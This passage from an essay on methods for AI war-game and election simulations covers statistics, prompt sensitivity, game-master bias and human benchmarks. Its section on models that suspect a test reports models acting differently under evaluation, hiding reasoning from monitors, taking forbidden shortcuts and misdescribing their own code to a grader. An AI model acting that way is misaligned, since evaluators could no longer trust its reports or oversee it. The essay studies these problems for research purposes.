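The closest human counterpart to the Coast and Inland game comes from the Transition Integrity Project's *Preventing a Disrupted Presidential Election and Transition* (2020). In June 2020 the project ran four games about the coming American presidential election. The 67 players, who included former governors, campaign staff and journalists, formed seven teams: the Trump and Biden campaigns, each party's elected officials, federal employees, the media and the public. A team could attempt any move. The other teams argued about whether it would work, and then referees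 and dice rolls determined the result.

| Election result at the start | How the game ended |
|---|---|
| Unclear | Both sides still claimed the presidency on Inauguration Day |
| Clear Biden win | Transfer of power |
| Trump won the Electoral College but lost the popular vote | Both sides still claimed the presidency on Inauguration Day |
| Narrow Biden win | Transfer of power, with the Secret Service escorting Trump out |

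In the third game, the Biden team encouraged California, Oregon and Washington to secede unless Republicans agreed to abolish the Electoral College, give statehood to Washington, D.C. and Puerto Rico, split California into five states and make Supreme Court justices retire at 70. No deal followed. Several players in the games doubted that the Trump team would honour any agreement made during the election period, an example of Fearon's commitment problem.

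The Biden team also tried in several games to negotiate a graceful exit for Trump, including a possible pardon, and the Trump team refused each time. Payne's models never made concessions either, but since human players also refused, a model's refusal need not come from its training. The organisers could not tell whether the Trump team's refusals predicted real behavior or whether the game rewarded partisanship. They had designed the scenarios to encourage aggressive moves, so two unresolved endings out of four do not imply a 50 percent chance of a constitutional crisis.

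In the fourth game, the crisis ended when people on the president's own side stopped supporting him. Four Republican senators recognised Biden's victory, and the heads of the military made it known that they were loyal to the Constitution. If a single agent plays all of Inland, no senators or generals can defect, so the game leaves out one of the main ways a takeover fails.

The organisers also noted that the games did not simulate legal strategy in any detail, had too few representatives of state officials and protest leaders, and could not fully capture the effects of the media. The military refused to support Trump in the games, but the organisers suspected that the real military's caution earlier that month had influenced the players.

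In the real election, as in all four games, Trump cast doubt on the result. In the fourth game, the legislatures of Michigan and Pennsylvania sent electors for Trump even though Biden had won those states. In reality, Trump's supporters signed rival certificates in seven states, but no legislature or governor endorsed them. A crowd stormed the Capitol on 6 January 2021, Congress finished the count within a day, and Biden took office. The players had predicted Trump's strategy well but overestimated how many state officials would go along with it. The organisers had warned that they did not know how realistic the officials' cooperation was.

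Conservatives also ran exercises. For its *79 Days Report* (2020), the Claremont Institute simulated an ambiguous result in detail and, like the Transition Integrity Project, expected no winner on election night. The Heritage Foundation (2024) describes a project that reused the Transition Integrity Project's name for new exercises before the 2024 election. The original project openly considered the Trump administration the main threat, so its games cannot show how a Democratic president who refused to leave would have fared.

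In *I Played a Game Simulating the Aftermath of the 2028 Election* (2026), Reason journalist Eric Boehm describes a game he joined in a newer series about 2028. About two dozen people divided into Nationalists, Institutionalists and Capitalists. The Capitalists wanted profits rather than power. The Democratic candidate had won five swing states by less than one percent each. By mid-November in the game, militias had joined the National Guard in Washington, troops had surrounded the president-elect's home, and the vice president was preparing to reject electors. Under a 2022 federal law, the vice president has no such power, so much of the outcome depends on whether the players treat the law as binding.

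The Atoll Society, which hosts these games, had run them 30 times by August 2026. If its organisers had classified every ending by the same criteria, they would have a human benchmark about as large as many LLM studies. But the games are meant to get people to plan for a crisis, and Boehm describes them more as preparation for institutional failure than as a way to predict it. The players also come from politics, finance, technology, academia and the media, and they face no real danger if their side loses.

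### What counts as a civil war

A war rate from a game can be compared with a historical rate only if both are based on roughly the same definition of war. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish research project, records an armed conflict when a government and an organised group fight over who governs or over territory, and at least 25 people die in battle in a calendar year. It calls the conflict a war if battle deaths reach 1,000 in a year. *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (Fearon and David Laitin, 2003) instead requires 1,000 deaths over the whole conflict, an average of at least 100 a year, and at least 100 on each side.

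These choices affect conclusions about the causes of civil war as well as the total count. In *What Is Civil War?*, Nicholas Sambanis (2004) compared the lists that researchers were using and found that they disagreed about which conflicts were civil wars and when they began. Some factors appeared to cause civil war when researchers used one list but not when they used another.

Two disputed elections show which violence the standard definitions count. After Kenya's December 2007 election, more than 1,100 people died before a power-sharing deal made the opposition leader prime minister. Most were killed in attacks between communities or by the police. The standard definitions exclude this violence because no rebel army was fighting the government. After Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 election, both candidates had themselves sworn in as president. About 3,000 people died before forces loyal to the internationally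 recognised winner, with French and United Nations support, captured his rival. UCDP counts the fighting in Côte d'Ivoire as an armed conflict.

The invented game's test for civil war would also exclude Kenya, because it requires armed units on both sides. But it has no minimum number of deaths, so it would count a skirmish between two police units in which nobody died. Chupilkin's definition, which counts a single attack as a war, is even further from the historical definitions.

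Historical rates also differ depending on whether they count wars under way or wars that begin. UCDP counted 61 conflicts involving at least one government in 2024, the most since 1946. They took place in 36 countries, almost a fifth of the world's total, but most had started in earlier years. Fearon and Laitin counted 127 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, or 2.3 a year. Their data cover about 6,600 country-years (one country observed for one year), so a new war began in roughly 2 percent of them. UCDP's lower threshold of 25 deaths gives a higher rate.

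### Why 30 percent and 2 percent can both be right

The invented game lasts twelve weeks. An annual rate of 2 percent, spread evenly over the year, is about 0.46 percent per twelve weeks, so a 30 percent war rate would be about 65 times the historical one. This ratio does not measure the agents' aggression, because every run of the game contains a fight over election rules between two armed factions, while hardly any real twelve-week period does.

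A fairer comparison takes account of how often such crises happen. Let *c* be the share of country-years with a crisis like Coast and Inland's, *w* the share of those crises that lead to civil war, and *b* the rate of new civil wars in all other country-years. The overall rate is then

*c* × *w* + (1 − *c*) × *b*

If the overall rate is 2 percent and *w* is the game's 30 percent, the result depends on *c*:

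| Country-years with such a crisis | Country-years in which one leads to civil war | Share of all new civil wars |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 15% |
| 5% | 1.5% | 75% |
| 10% | 3% | 150%, which is impossible |

A war rate of 30 percent is compatible with the historical record only if such crises occur in fewer than one country-year in 15. If they are more common, the game produces war too often to serve as a forecast. This limit also depends on how war is defined. If only half of the game's wars would have killed 1,000 people, the comparable war rate is 15 percent, and the limit rises to about two country-years in 15.

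Comparing the game with high-risk countries is of limited use. Barbara Walter (2022), in *How Civil Wars Start*, puts the annual risk of civil war at just under 4 percent for countries that are partly democratic and whose parties divide along lines of identity. At 4 percent a year, the chance of at least one civil war within ten years is about 34 percent, which is similar to the game's result, but the game covers only twelve weeks. The category of partly democratic countries is also disputed. James Vreeland (2008), in *The Effect of Political Regime on Civil War*, pointed out that the usual scale of democracy places some countries in the middle partly because of political violence. When he removed the components of the scale that reflect violence, the link between partly democratic government and civil war disappeared.

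The right benchmark would be a list of real disputes over election rules between factions able to fight, including disputes that ended peacefully. The list would include the American election of 1876, in which several states sent competing sets of electors and the parties settled days before the inauguration. The Transition Integrity Project considers it the closest parallel to 2020, and notes that the settlement kept the peace by ending Reconstruction, the federal effort to protect the rights of Black Southerners after the Civil War. In a game, that settlement would count as an agreement, although the people who lost most from it had no part in the negotiations.

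### Election rules and real conflict

Historical data can also be used to test whether the conditions that matter in theory matter in practice. *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* (Lars-Erik Cederman, Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min, 2010) found that ethnic groups were more likely to rebel if they had no share in executive power, and especially if they had recently lost it. That fits the prediction that a faction fights to avoid a decline in its position. In contrast, Fearon and Laitin had found that poverty, weak government and terrain that favours guerrillas predicted civil war, while ethnic diversity and lack of democracy did not once they took income into account.

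The studies disagree partly because some measured diversity and others measured exclusion. A country can be diverse without excluding anyone, so diversity is a poor measure of exclusion. The effect of exclusion is also hard to estimate because governments don't choose whom to exclude at random. A government may shut out a group because it already expects that group to rebel, so the risk of rebellion may precede the exclusion. It may also bring its most dangerous rivals into government to keep them quiet, which would make exclusion look safer than it is. Coast is a party rather than an ethnic group, and a district map keeps it out of power, so even a solid finding about ethnic exclusion applies to it only loosely.

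Philip Roessler (2011), in *The Enemy Within*, argues that African rulers have often had to choose between two risks, because giving rivals posts in the government or army makes civil war less likely but puts them in a better position to stage a coup. If he is right, researchers running a game about Coast and Inland should report civil wars and takeovers together. Giving Coast half the police might halve the number of civil wars but double the number of takeovers, which would look like a success if only wars were counted.

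In *Ethnicity, Political Systems, and Civil Wars*, Marta Reynal-Querol (2002) found fewer civil wars under proportional representation. But parties choose electoral systems with their own prospects in mind, so the causation could run the other way. Factions that already expect to live together may be the ones willing to adopt proportional rules. In a game, a researcher can avoid this problem by assigning the electoral system at random.

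Agreements to share power raise the same difficulty. In *Institutionalizing Peace*, Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie (2003) studied 38 civil war settlements and found that peace lasted longer when the sides agreed to share more kinds of power, such as military command and control of territory as well as seats in government. However, sides that trusted each other more may have signed fuller agreements. In *Power Sharing*, Nils-Christian Bormann, Cederman and colleagues (2019) separated the formal rules from what leaders did, and found that the rules reduced conflict largely by leading groups to share office in practice. If a game ends when both agents sign, researchers can observe the rules but not whether the factions would go on to share office.

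In *Time to Kill*, Dawn Brancati and Jack Snyder (2013) found that holding elections soon after a civil war made renewed fighting more likely, though disarming the fighters and sharing power reduced the danger. The twelve-week deadline in the invented game may therefore cause some of its wars, which a designer could test by giving the agents a year. But Inland's agent could cite this research as an excuse to postpone the vote indefinitely.

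## How to read a small game study

Suppose a team plays a simulated game ten times and three runs end in civil war. Ten runs are too few to conclude that AI agents go to war about 30 percent of the time. If the true rate were 15 percent, about 18 percent of ten-run studies would have three or more wars, and if it were 50 percent, about 17 percent would have three or fewer.

### What ten runs can tell

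A 95 percent confidence interval is a range produced by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 percent of studies. The Wilson interval, which suits small samples, contains every rate *p* that satisfies

(0.3 − *p*)² ≤ 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/10

The observed war rate of 30 percent lies within 1.96 standard errors of any true rate from about 11 to 60 percent. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all rates as equally likely gives 11 to 61 percent. So the result fits agents that go to war in anywhere from one run out of nine to three out of five.

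Many papers use a simpler formula, which puts the observed rate in place of *p* on the right-hand side. It relies on the central limit theorem, a result about averages of large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the formula on 80,000 simulated sets of results with known true rates. Even with 100 data points, its 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. The paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

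If none of the ten runs ends in war, the simple formula gives an interval from 0 to 0, which wrongly implies that war is impossible. Agents with a true war rate *p* stay peaceful in all ten runs with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which only falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 26 percent. Ten peaceful runs are therefore compatible with war in up to about one game in four. Bringing that limit below 5 percent takes 59 peaceful runs, and bringing it below 1 percent takes 299. For Sonnet's 20 peaceful games in the basic version of Chupilkin's experiment, the limit is 14 percent.

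Comparisons need even more runs. Say the team removes the agents' message channel, plays ten more games and gets six wars instead of three. If the nine wars were distributed at random among the twenty games, a split at least this uneven between the two versions would occur 37 percent of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.37). With three wars in the first version, the second would need nine in its ten games to pass the usual threshold of 0.05. The channel may still make a difference. If the true rates were 30 and 60 percent, the team would need between 40 and 50 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

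### Why more runs of one prompt don't solve the problem

If the team played the same game 1,000 times and 300 runs ended in war, the confidence interval for the rate of war would shrink to between 27 and 33 percent. That range would apply only to that briefing, that model and that balance of forces. Readers who want to know about disputes over election rules in general would learn more from other scenarios than from additional runs of this one.

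Runs of the same scenario tend to resemble each other, so each new one adds less information. If a study has *n* runs in total, *m* runs of each scenario, and a correlation ρ between runs of the same scenario, it is worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent runs. The table shows different ways to spend 100 runs when ρ is 0.5.

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Worth this many independent runs |
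|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 18 |
| 20 | 5 | 33 |
| 50 | 2 | 67 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 |

Runs of the same scenario tend to end alike, so they provide less information than the same number of independent runs. If the correlation between their outcomes is 0.5, even a million runs of a single scenario provide no more information about the war rate across scenarios than two independent runs would. With ten scenarios of ten runs each and the same correlation, 30 wars in 100 runs give a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 14 to 53 percent. Treating all the runs as independent would give an interval of 22 to 40 percent, which is too narrow.

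A correlation of 0.5 is a plausible assumption. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* had eight models answer each of several thousand prompts five times, with the options reshuffled each time. It measured agreement between the five answers with Krippendorff's alpha, which is closely related to this correlation and is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On questions about escalation, alpha ranged from 0.46 for DeepSeek to 0.78 for Gemini.

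The same data also show that a single run of a scenario is a poor basis for discussing that scenario. All five answers agreed on just 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. Single runs of many different scenarios can still give a good average. The prompts were one-off multiple-choice questions, and runs of a twelve-round game could differ more because chance has more opportunities to change the result.

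Adding agents to a game does not add independent observations. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) had eight copies of a Qwen model discuss a budget for 30 rounds. Before and after, each copy answered a short personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget. Their answers changed by about 0.18 points per trait more than those of copies given the same private briefs but no discussion. Zheng, Luo and Luu conclude that each group of interacting agents counts as one observation.

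That conclusion is right because agents in one run read each other's messages and share a history, so ten runs with eight agents each are ten observations of how a game ends. Likewise, Payne's 285 explicit threats came from only 21 games, and a few unusual games could have supplied many of them. The questionnaire is weaker support for the conclusion. Copies that spent the same 30 rounds writing alone showed about three quarters of the change, so much of it came from producing text rather than from talking to others.

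### Wording and menus

The layout of an instruction can affect a game's results more than the feature a researcher wants to study. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, told agents in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma to think strategically and maximise their payoff. They wrote this instruction as a paragraph, bullet list or table, and ran 30 games in each condition. Changing only the format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points, while the same change shifted another model's rate by one point.

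Public messages lowered the war rate in Chupilkin's game by 22.5 percentage points. Each version of the game used only one wording, so nobody knows whether the effect would hold if the rules were presented as a table.

Some simulations are less fragile. *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents* (2026) examined an epidemic simulation and found its results robust to changes in the prompt. Because sensitivity can differ between games and between models, readers cannot infer it from another study, and authors have to measure it in their own game.

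Framing can also determine which behavior a study measures. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), a model advises the only nuclear power in a conflict between two invented nations. After nine scripted rounds of escalation, the model chooses the last move, with no possibility of retaliation. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine played when the same decision was presented as a move in a board game. Counting strikes in the board game therefore doesn't measure how often those models would refuse the direct question. Some models also recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

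A fixed menu of choices can hide what an agent would otherwise do. In a check on *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions and let the models write their own answer. The models did this in 19 percent of responses to questions about escalation and 39 percent of responses to other questions. On arms control, where the original menu offered only "cooperate" or "do not cooperate", 14 of 24 responses rejected both, and all 14 proposed to cooperate on certain conditions. A deal over election rules consists mainly of such conditions. If Coast's agent were willing to sign only after Inland disarmed its militia, but could choose only "sign" or "refuse", the log would record a refusal and omit the condition.

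A long menu has the opposite problem of suggesting actions to the agents. Le and colleagues found that merely naming an action made agents much more likely to take it. An option's position can also matter. When Llama answered the two-option questions on arms control, it picked the second option 65 percent of the time. Shuffling the options on every run is an easy way to cancel out this preference.

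### The game master's judgement

An error by the game master can change an ending even if both agents play perfectly. A 2026 simulation of the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most human intellectual work, shows how much can depend on the judges. Four companies compete for money, influence and computing power, each played by its own model, so Claude plays Anthropic and DeepSeek's model plays DeepSeek. Juries of Claude, GPT and Gemini check whether moves obey the rules, score the players and the state of the world, and adjust the values of the United States and China.

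Early versions used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges, and both struggled with the arithmetic needed to enforce resource limits. Newer models fixed this. But if a game master miscounted seats in the Coast and Inland game, it could wrongly give Inland a majority, and the rest of the run would still look coherent. Ordinary code should therefore do the arithmetic, as it does in the simulation behind *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), where models make only the strategic decisions, such as where to invest, and fixed rules handle scores and changes in the state of the world.

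A jury can be biased even when the scores are calculated better. In test runs of the AGI race, Claude consistently improved its score the most, but it also sat on the juries, while DeepSeek's model did not. The juries may have favored Claude, or Claude may simply have played well, and using a jury without Claude would be an easy way to find out. The weights in the final score also influenced how the agents played. They gathered computing power and capital when the formula for resources counted for more, and communicated more honestly and showed more restraint when the juries' view of their conduct did.

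Each game had three turns, one per simulated year, and the study acknowledges that games this short provide no evidence about long-term stability. It ran dozens of games and describes the differences between scenarios as preliminary. The same caution applies to election rules, because a three-turn game can't show whether a loser would accept defeat at the second election.

Some rulings, such as whether a speech incites violence, cannot be reduced to code. If one model rules that a police alert caused panic and another rules that nobody noticed it, the war rate depends partly on the choice of game master. A team can at least send the same moves to several game masters, including a human, and report how often the ending changes.

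Judging the quality of negotiations is harder still. In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) found that measures of how a debate unfolded matched human judgements better than agreement among the agents or an LLM's overall score did. One of these measures is an imbalance score, based on how often each agent draws the others towards its position. With two agents, the score is 0 if both do so equally often, about 0.53 if Inland's agent accounts for nine of every ten shifts, and 1 if it accounts for all of them. When an agreement has a score near 1, one side seems to have given in to the other instead of both compromising.

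The measures have two weaknesses for this purpose. Part of each score still comes from an LLM, which rates how well the agents justify their shifts. Pitre and colleagues also regard changing one's mind as a sign of healthy debate, but an agent that represents a faction may be failing it by repeatedly changing its mind.

### Stories and average people

Language models are trained on many accounts of coups, stolen elections and civil wars, both real and fictional, and these stories seldom end in compromise. An agent may start a war because its incentives favour it, or because such stories usually continue that way. The evidence for the second possibility is indirect. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* placed different countries in otherwise identical scenarios. Averaged over the eight models, the share of nuclear threats and strikes was 31 percent when the model advised North Korea and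 about 10 percent when it advised the United States. In a sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the responses for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first, although that policy was not in the scenario.

Some of these differences may be sensible, since real nuclear doctrines differ. They still confirm that a name adds information the designer never wrote down. "Coast" and "Inland" have fewer associations than "Democrats" and "Republicans", but militias, a capital and an uncertified count may be enough to evoke the events of January 2021. One test is to rewrite the game as two firms dividing a market, keeping the moves and payoffs but changing their names. The team would need several rewrites of each kind, because Ye and colleagues' results suggest that almost any rewording can change behavior.

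Models also tend to portray average people. Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, interviewed Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab about political parties that replace focus groups with simulated voters. Novelli said that models imitate typical behavior well but reproduce outliers badly, even though outliers often sway everyone else. He would accept simulated voters for internal brainstorming, but not for deciding whether to enter an alliance. A game populated by average politicians may miss the militia commander who could start a civil war by firing without orders, or the few senators who could stop a takeover by breaking with their leader.

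Checking whether simulated people behave realistically is difficult, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* describes the methods as still immature. Some researchers interview their agents and have people rate how believable they are. But Inland's prime minister might sound like a frightened politician and still attack when frightened politicians usually negotiate. For this reason, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using simulations to generate hypotheses and rehearse field experiments, but not to replace those experiments.

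### The runs nobody sees

A study can report every number correctly and still mislead if the researchers chose which runs to publish. Suppose a team tests ten versions of a briefing, plays each one ten times, and publishes only the version that produced the most wars. Even if the true war rate is 10 percent for every version, there is about a 52 percent chance that at least one version produces three or more wars. Readers could then see "3 wars in 10 games" without knowing about the other 90.

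Designers can favor eventful games without being dishonest. They revise a game until it "works", and a game in which nothing happens can easily seem broken. They may also choose which runs to publish, as Emergence AI did for each town.

Authors have similar freedom in choosing a measure. Zheng and colleagues tried three measures unrelated to the topic of discussion in two scenarios each. The personality questionnaire met their criteria in both scenarios, while the tests of conformity and consistency each did so in only one. They made the questionnaire their main outcome and say that they had not registered this choice in advance. Its p-values are small enough that the choice probably matters little there. But with 3 wars in 10 runs, choosing between "war", "any violence" and "any threat" after seeing the results could largely determine the headline finding.

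### Models that suspect a test

A briefing with two neatly opposed factions and numbered rounds looks artificial, and current models detect such cues. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published by the British government's AI Security Institute on December 2, describes pre-release tests of models. In 96 percent of episodes in one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

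A model may consider that it is being tested without acting on that thought. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, reviewers linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Anthropic did not report the size or direction of the effect.

Other experiments gave mixed results on whether models look safer in tests than they are. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) summarises tests by Apollo Research in which models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed the models' awareness of being tested, and less when they increased it. That would make models look safer in tests than they are. But *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use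 at OpenAI, and all six behaved worse in the tests.

Hsu and Arnesen argue that an agent's belief about the purpose of a test affects its behavior more than the suspicion that it is being tested. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose improved the results substantially, and telling it a wrong one made them worse. The LessWrong writer peralice (2026) reports a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Adding one line, which said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior, cut the rate at which Claude Fable 5.2 took forbidden shortcuts from 34 to 7 percent. This result may be consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's explanation, even though mentioning the test changed the model's behavior, because the line also hints at the test's purpose. The same line barely affected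 the previous version of the model, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

An agent's behavior in a war game may depend on what it thinks is being tested. It may attack to win if it thinks the game is a test of strategic skill, but negotiate patiently with anyone if it thinks the game is a test for dangerous behavior. The same model could therefore go to war in 60 percent of games or in none, and neither rate would predict its behavior as a real negotiator. A team can measure part of this problem by telling some agents that the game tests skill, others that it tests restraint, and a third group nothing.

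Searching transcripts for signs of suspicion is not enough, because a model can recognize a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites British government tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. The private texts in a game are also becoming a less complete record of the agents' reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, recent models are better than earlier ones at keeping specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so over very long texts. GPT-6 Astra could solve competition problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any steps. An agent with that ability might plan an attack without mentioning it in its private text.

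### What small studies are good for

Ten runs can still be useful despite these problems. If nobody thought that agents could write a constitution that relies on an enforcer that doesn't exist, one run in which they do is a discovery, however often it happens. A tester who finds a loophole in draft election rules needs to reproduce it, but doesn't need to know how often agents would use it. Small studies also cost little enough that researchers can try many designs before paying for a large one.

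A few runs can be enough to detect a large effect. If all five runs of one version end in war and all five of another end in peace, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.008. Researchers can also save a game just before the decisive round and replay it with one change, which they cannot do with human games or real crises. Replaying from the same point removes the differences between runs that build up in earlier rounds.

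Small studies can also show how a game reached its ending. In Ali's bargaining game, the record of offers showed that the votes failed because of a poor proposer.

The usual objection to relying on transcripts is that vivid ones mislead. Readers remember one dramatic coup more easily than nine runs that ended in an agreement on district lines. They may then mistake a rare ending for a typical one, and a well-written explanation for the real cause.

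There is good evidence for this worry. In Chupilkin's game, the agents' messages about trust and shared gains seemed to explain why communication reduced war, but the timing of the attacks ruled that explanation out. The LessWrong experiment on shortcuts is an even better example. When peralice skimmed the runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's account was so convincing that the grader seemed wrong. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed what its code did.

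In both cases, though, a closer reading of the same logs corrected the mistake. The danger comes from reading only a few striking passages. A team can reduce it by publishing randomly chosen transcripts beside the striking ones, and by turning each explanation into a prediction. If the agents say that Inland attacked because it feared losing control of the police, a version in which Inland keeps the police should have fewer wars. If the rate of war stays the same, the stated fear doesn't explain the attacks.

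### Which claims to believe

Ye and colleagues argue that a study needs stricter checks the more it claims. If it only explores what might happen, researchers need to show that the result does not depend on a single prompt, random seed or model. If it explains why something happens, they also need to vary the agents' memory, the way the agents interact and the outcome measure. A study that recommends a policy needs the strictest checks, because readers may take it as a forecast.

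The table applies this to the invented study, in which war broke out in 3 of 10 runs with messages and 6 of 10 without them. Neither version produced a takeover. The example assumes that every run used the same model and briefing.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can end up in civil war under these rules | Supported | It happened three times |
| With this model and briefing, war is more common than 1 run in 20 | Supported | At that rate, three or more wars in ten runs would happen about 1 percent of the time |
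| The draft rules contain a loophole | Supported, if a run used it and a replay confirms it | One working example is enough |
| Messages make war less likely | Suggested | The difference points that way, but p = 0.37 |
| Inland attacks because it fears losing power later | Suggested | The agents wrote this, and nobody has yet removed the cause of the fear |
| Agents do not seize power in this game | Not supported | No takeovers in 20 runs still allows a rate of up to 14 percent |
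| This model is more warlike than others | Not supported | The study tested no other model |
| Thirty percent of real disputes like this end in civil war | Not supported | The players are not people, and the study has no historical comparison |
| Countries should adopt the rules that kept the agents at peace | Not supported | The result may depend on the wording, the model or the game master |

Authors can make a small study much more informative with the following steps:

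1. Before the first run, register the tests for each ending, the main outcome, the comparisons and the number of runs. Changes made during trial runs are fine if the final results come from new runs.
2. Publish every run, including trials, crashes and refusals, with the full prompts, exact model versions, dates and settings.
3. Spend the budget on different scenarios before repeating any of them many times. With 100 runs, 20 scenarios of five runs each still reveal how much repeated runs vary.
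4. Write each briefing in several formats, swap the names and strengths of the factions, shuffle the options and let agents propose moves that are not on the menu.
5. Use at least three models from different companies, and let each play both sides. Report the results for each model separately, since an average can hide opposite behavior.
6. Leave arithmetic and legal thresholds to code. Have a second game master and a human repeat a random sample of the other rulings without knowing the first verdict.
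7. Include a peaceful control scenario, with the same agents and the same weapons but nothing worth fighting over. The earlier war game described in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* had a neutral start, with no invasion or cyberattack, and the models escalated there too. If Coast and Inland fight over nothing, the election rules are not what causes their wars.
8. Tell different groups of agents different things about the purpose of the game, and report how much the endings change.
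9. Give the same briefings and menus to people, as the instructors in Solopova and colleagues' study did with their students, and have at least two human groups play each side, to show how much people differ among themselves.
10. Give an interval with every rate, count runs rather than agents or messages, and state which scenarios and models the claim covers.
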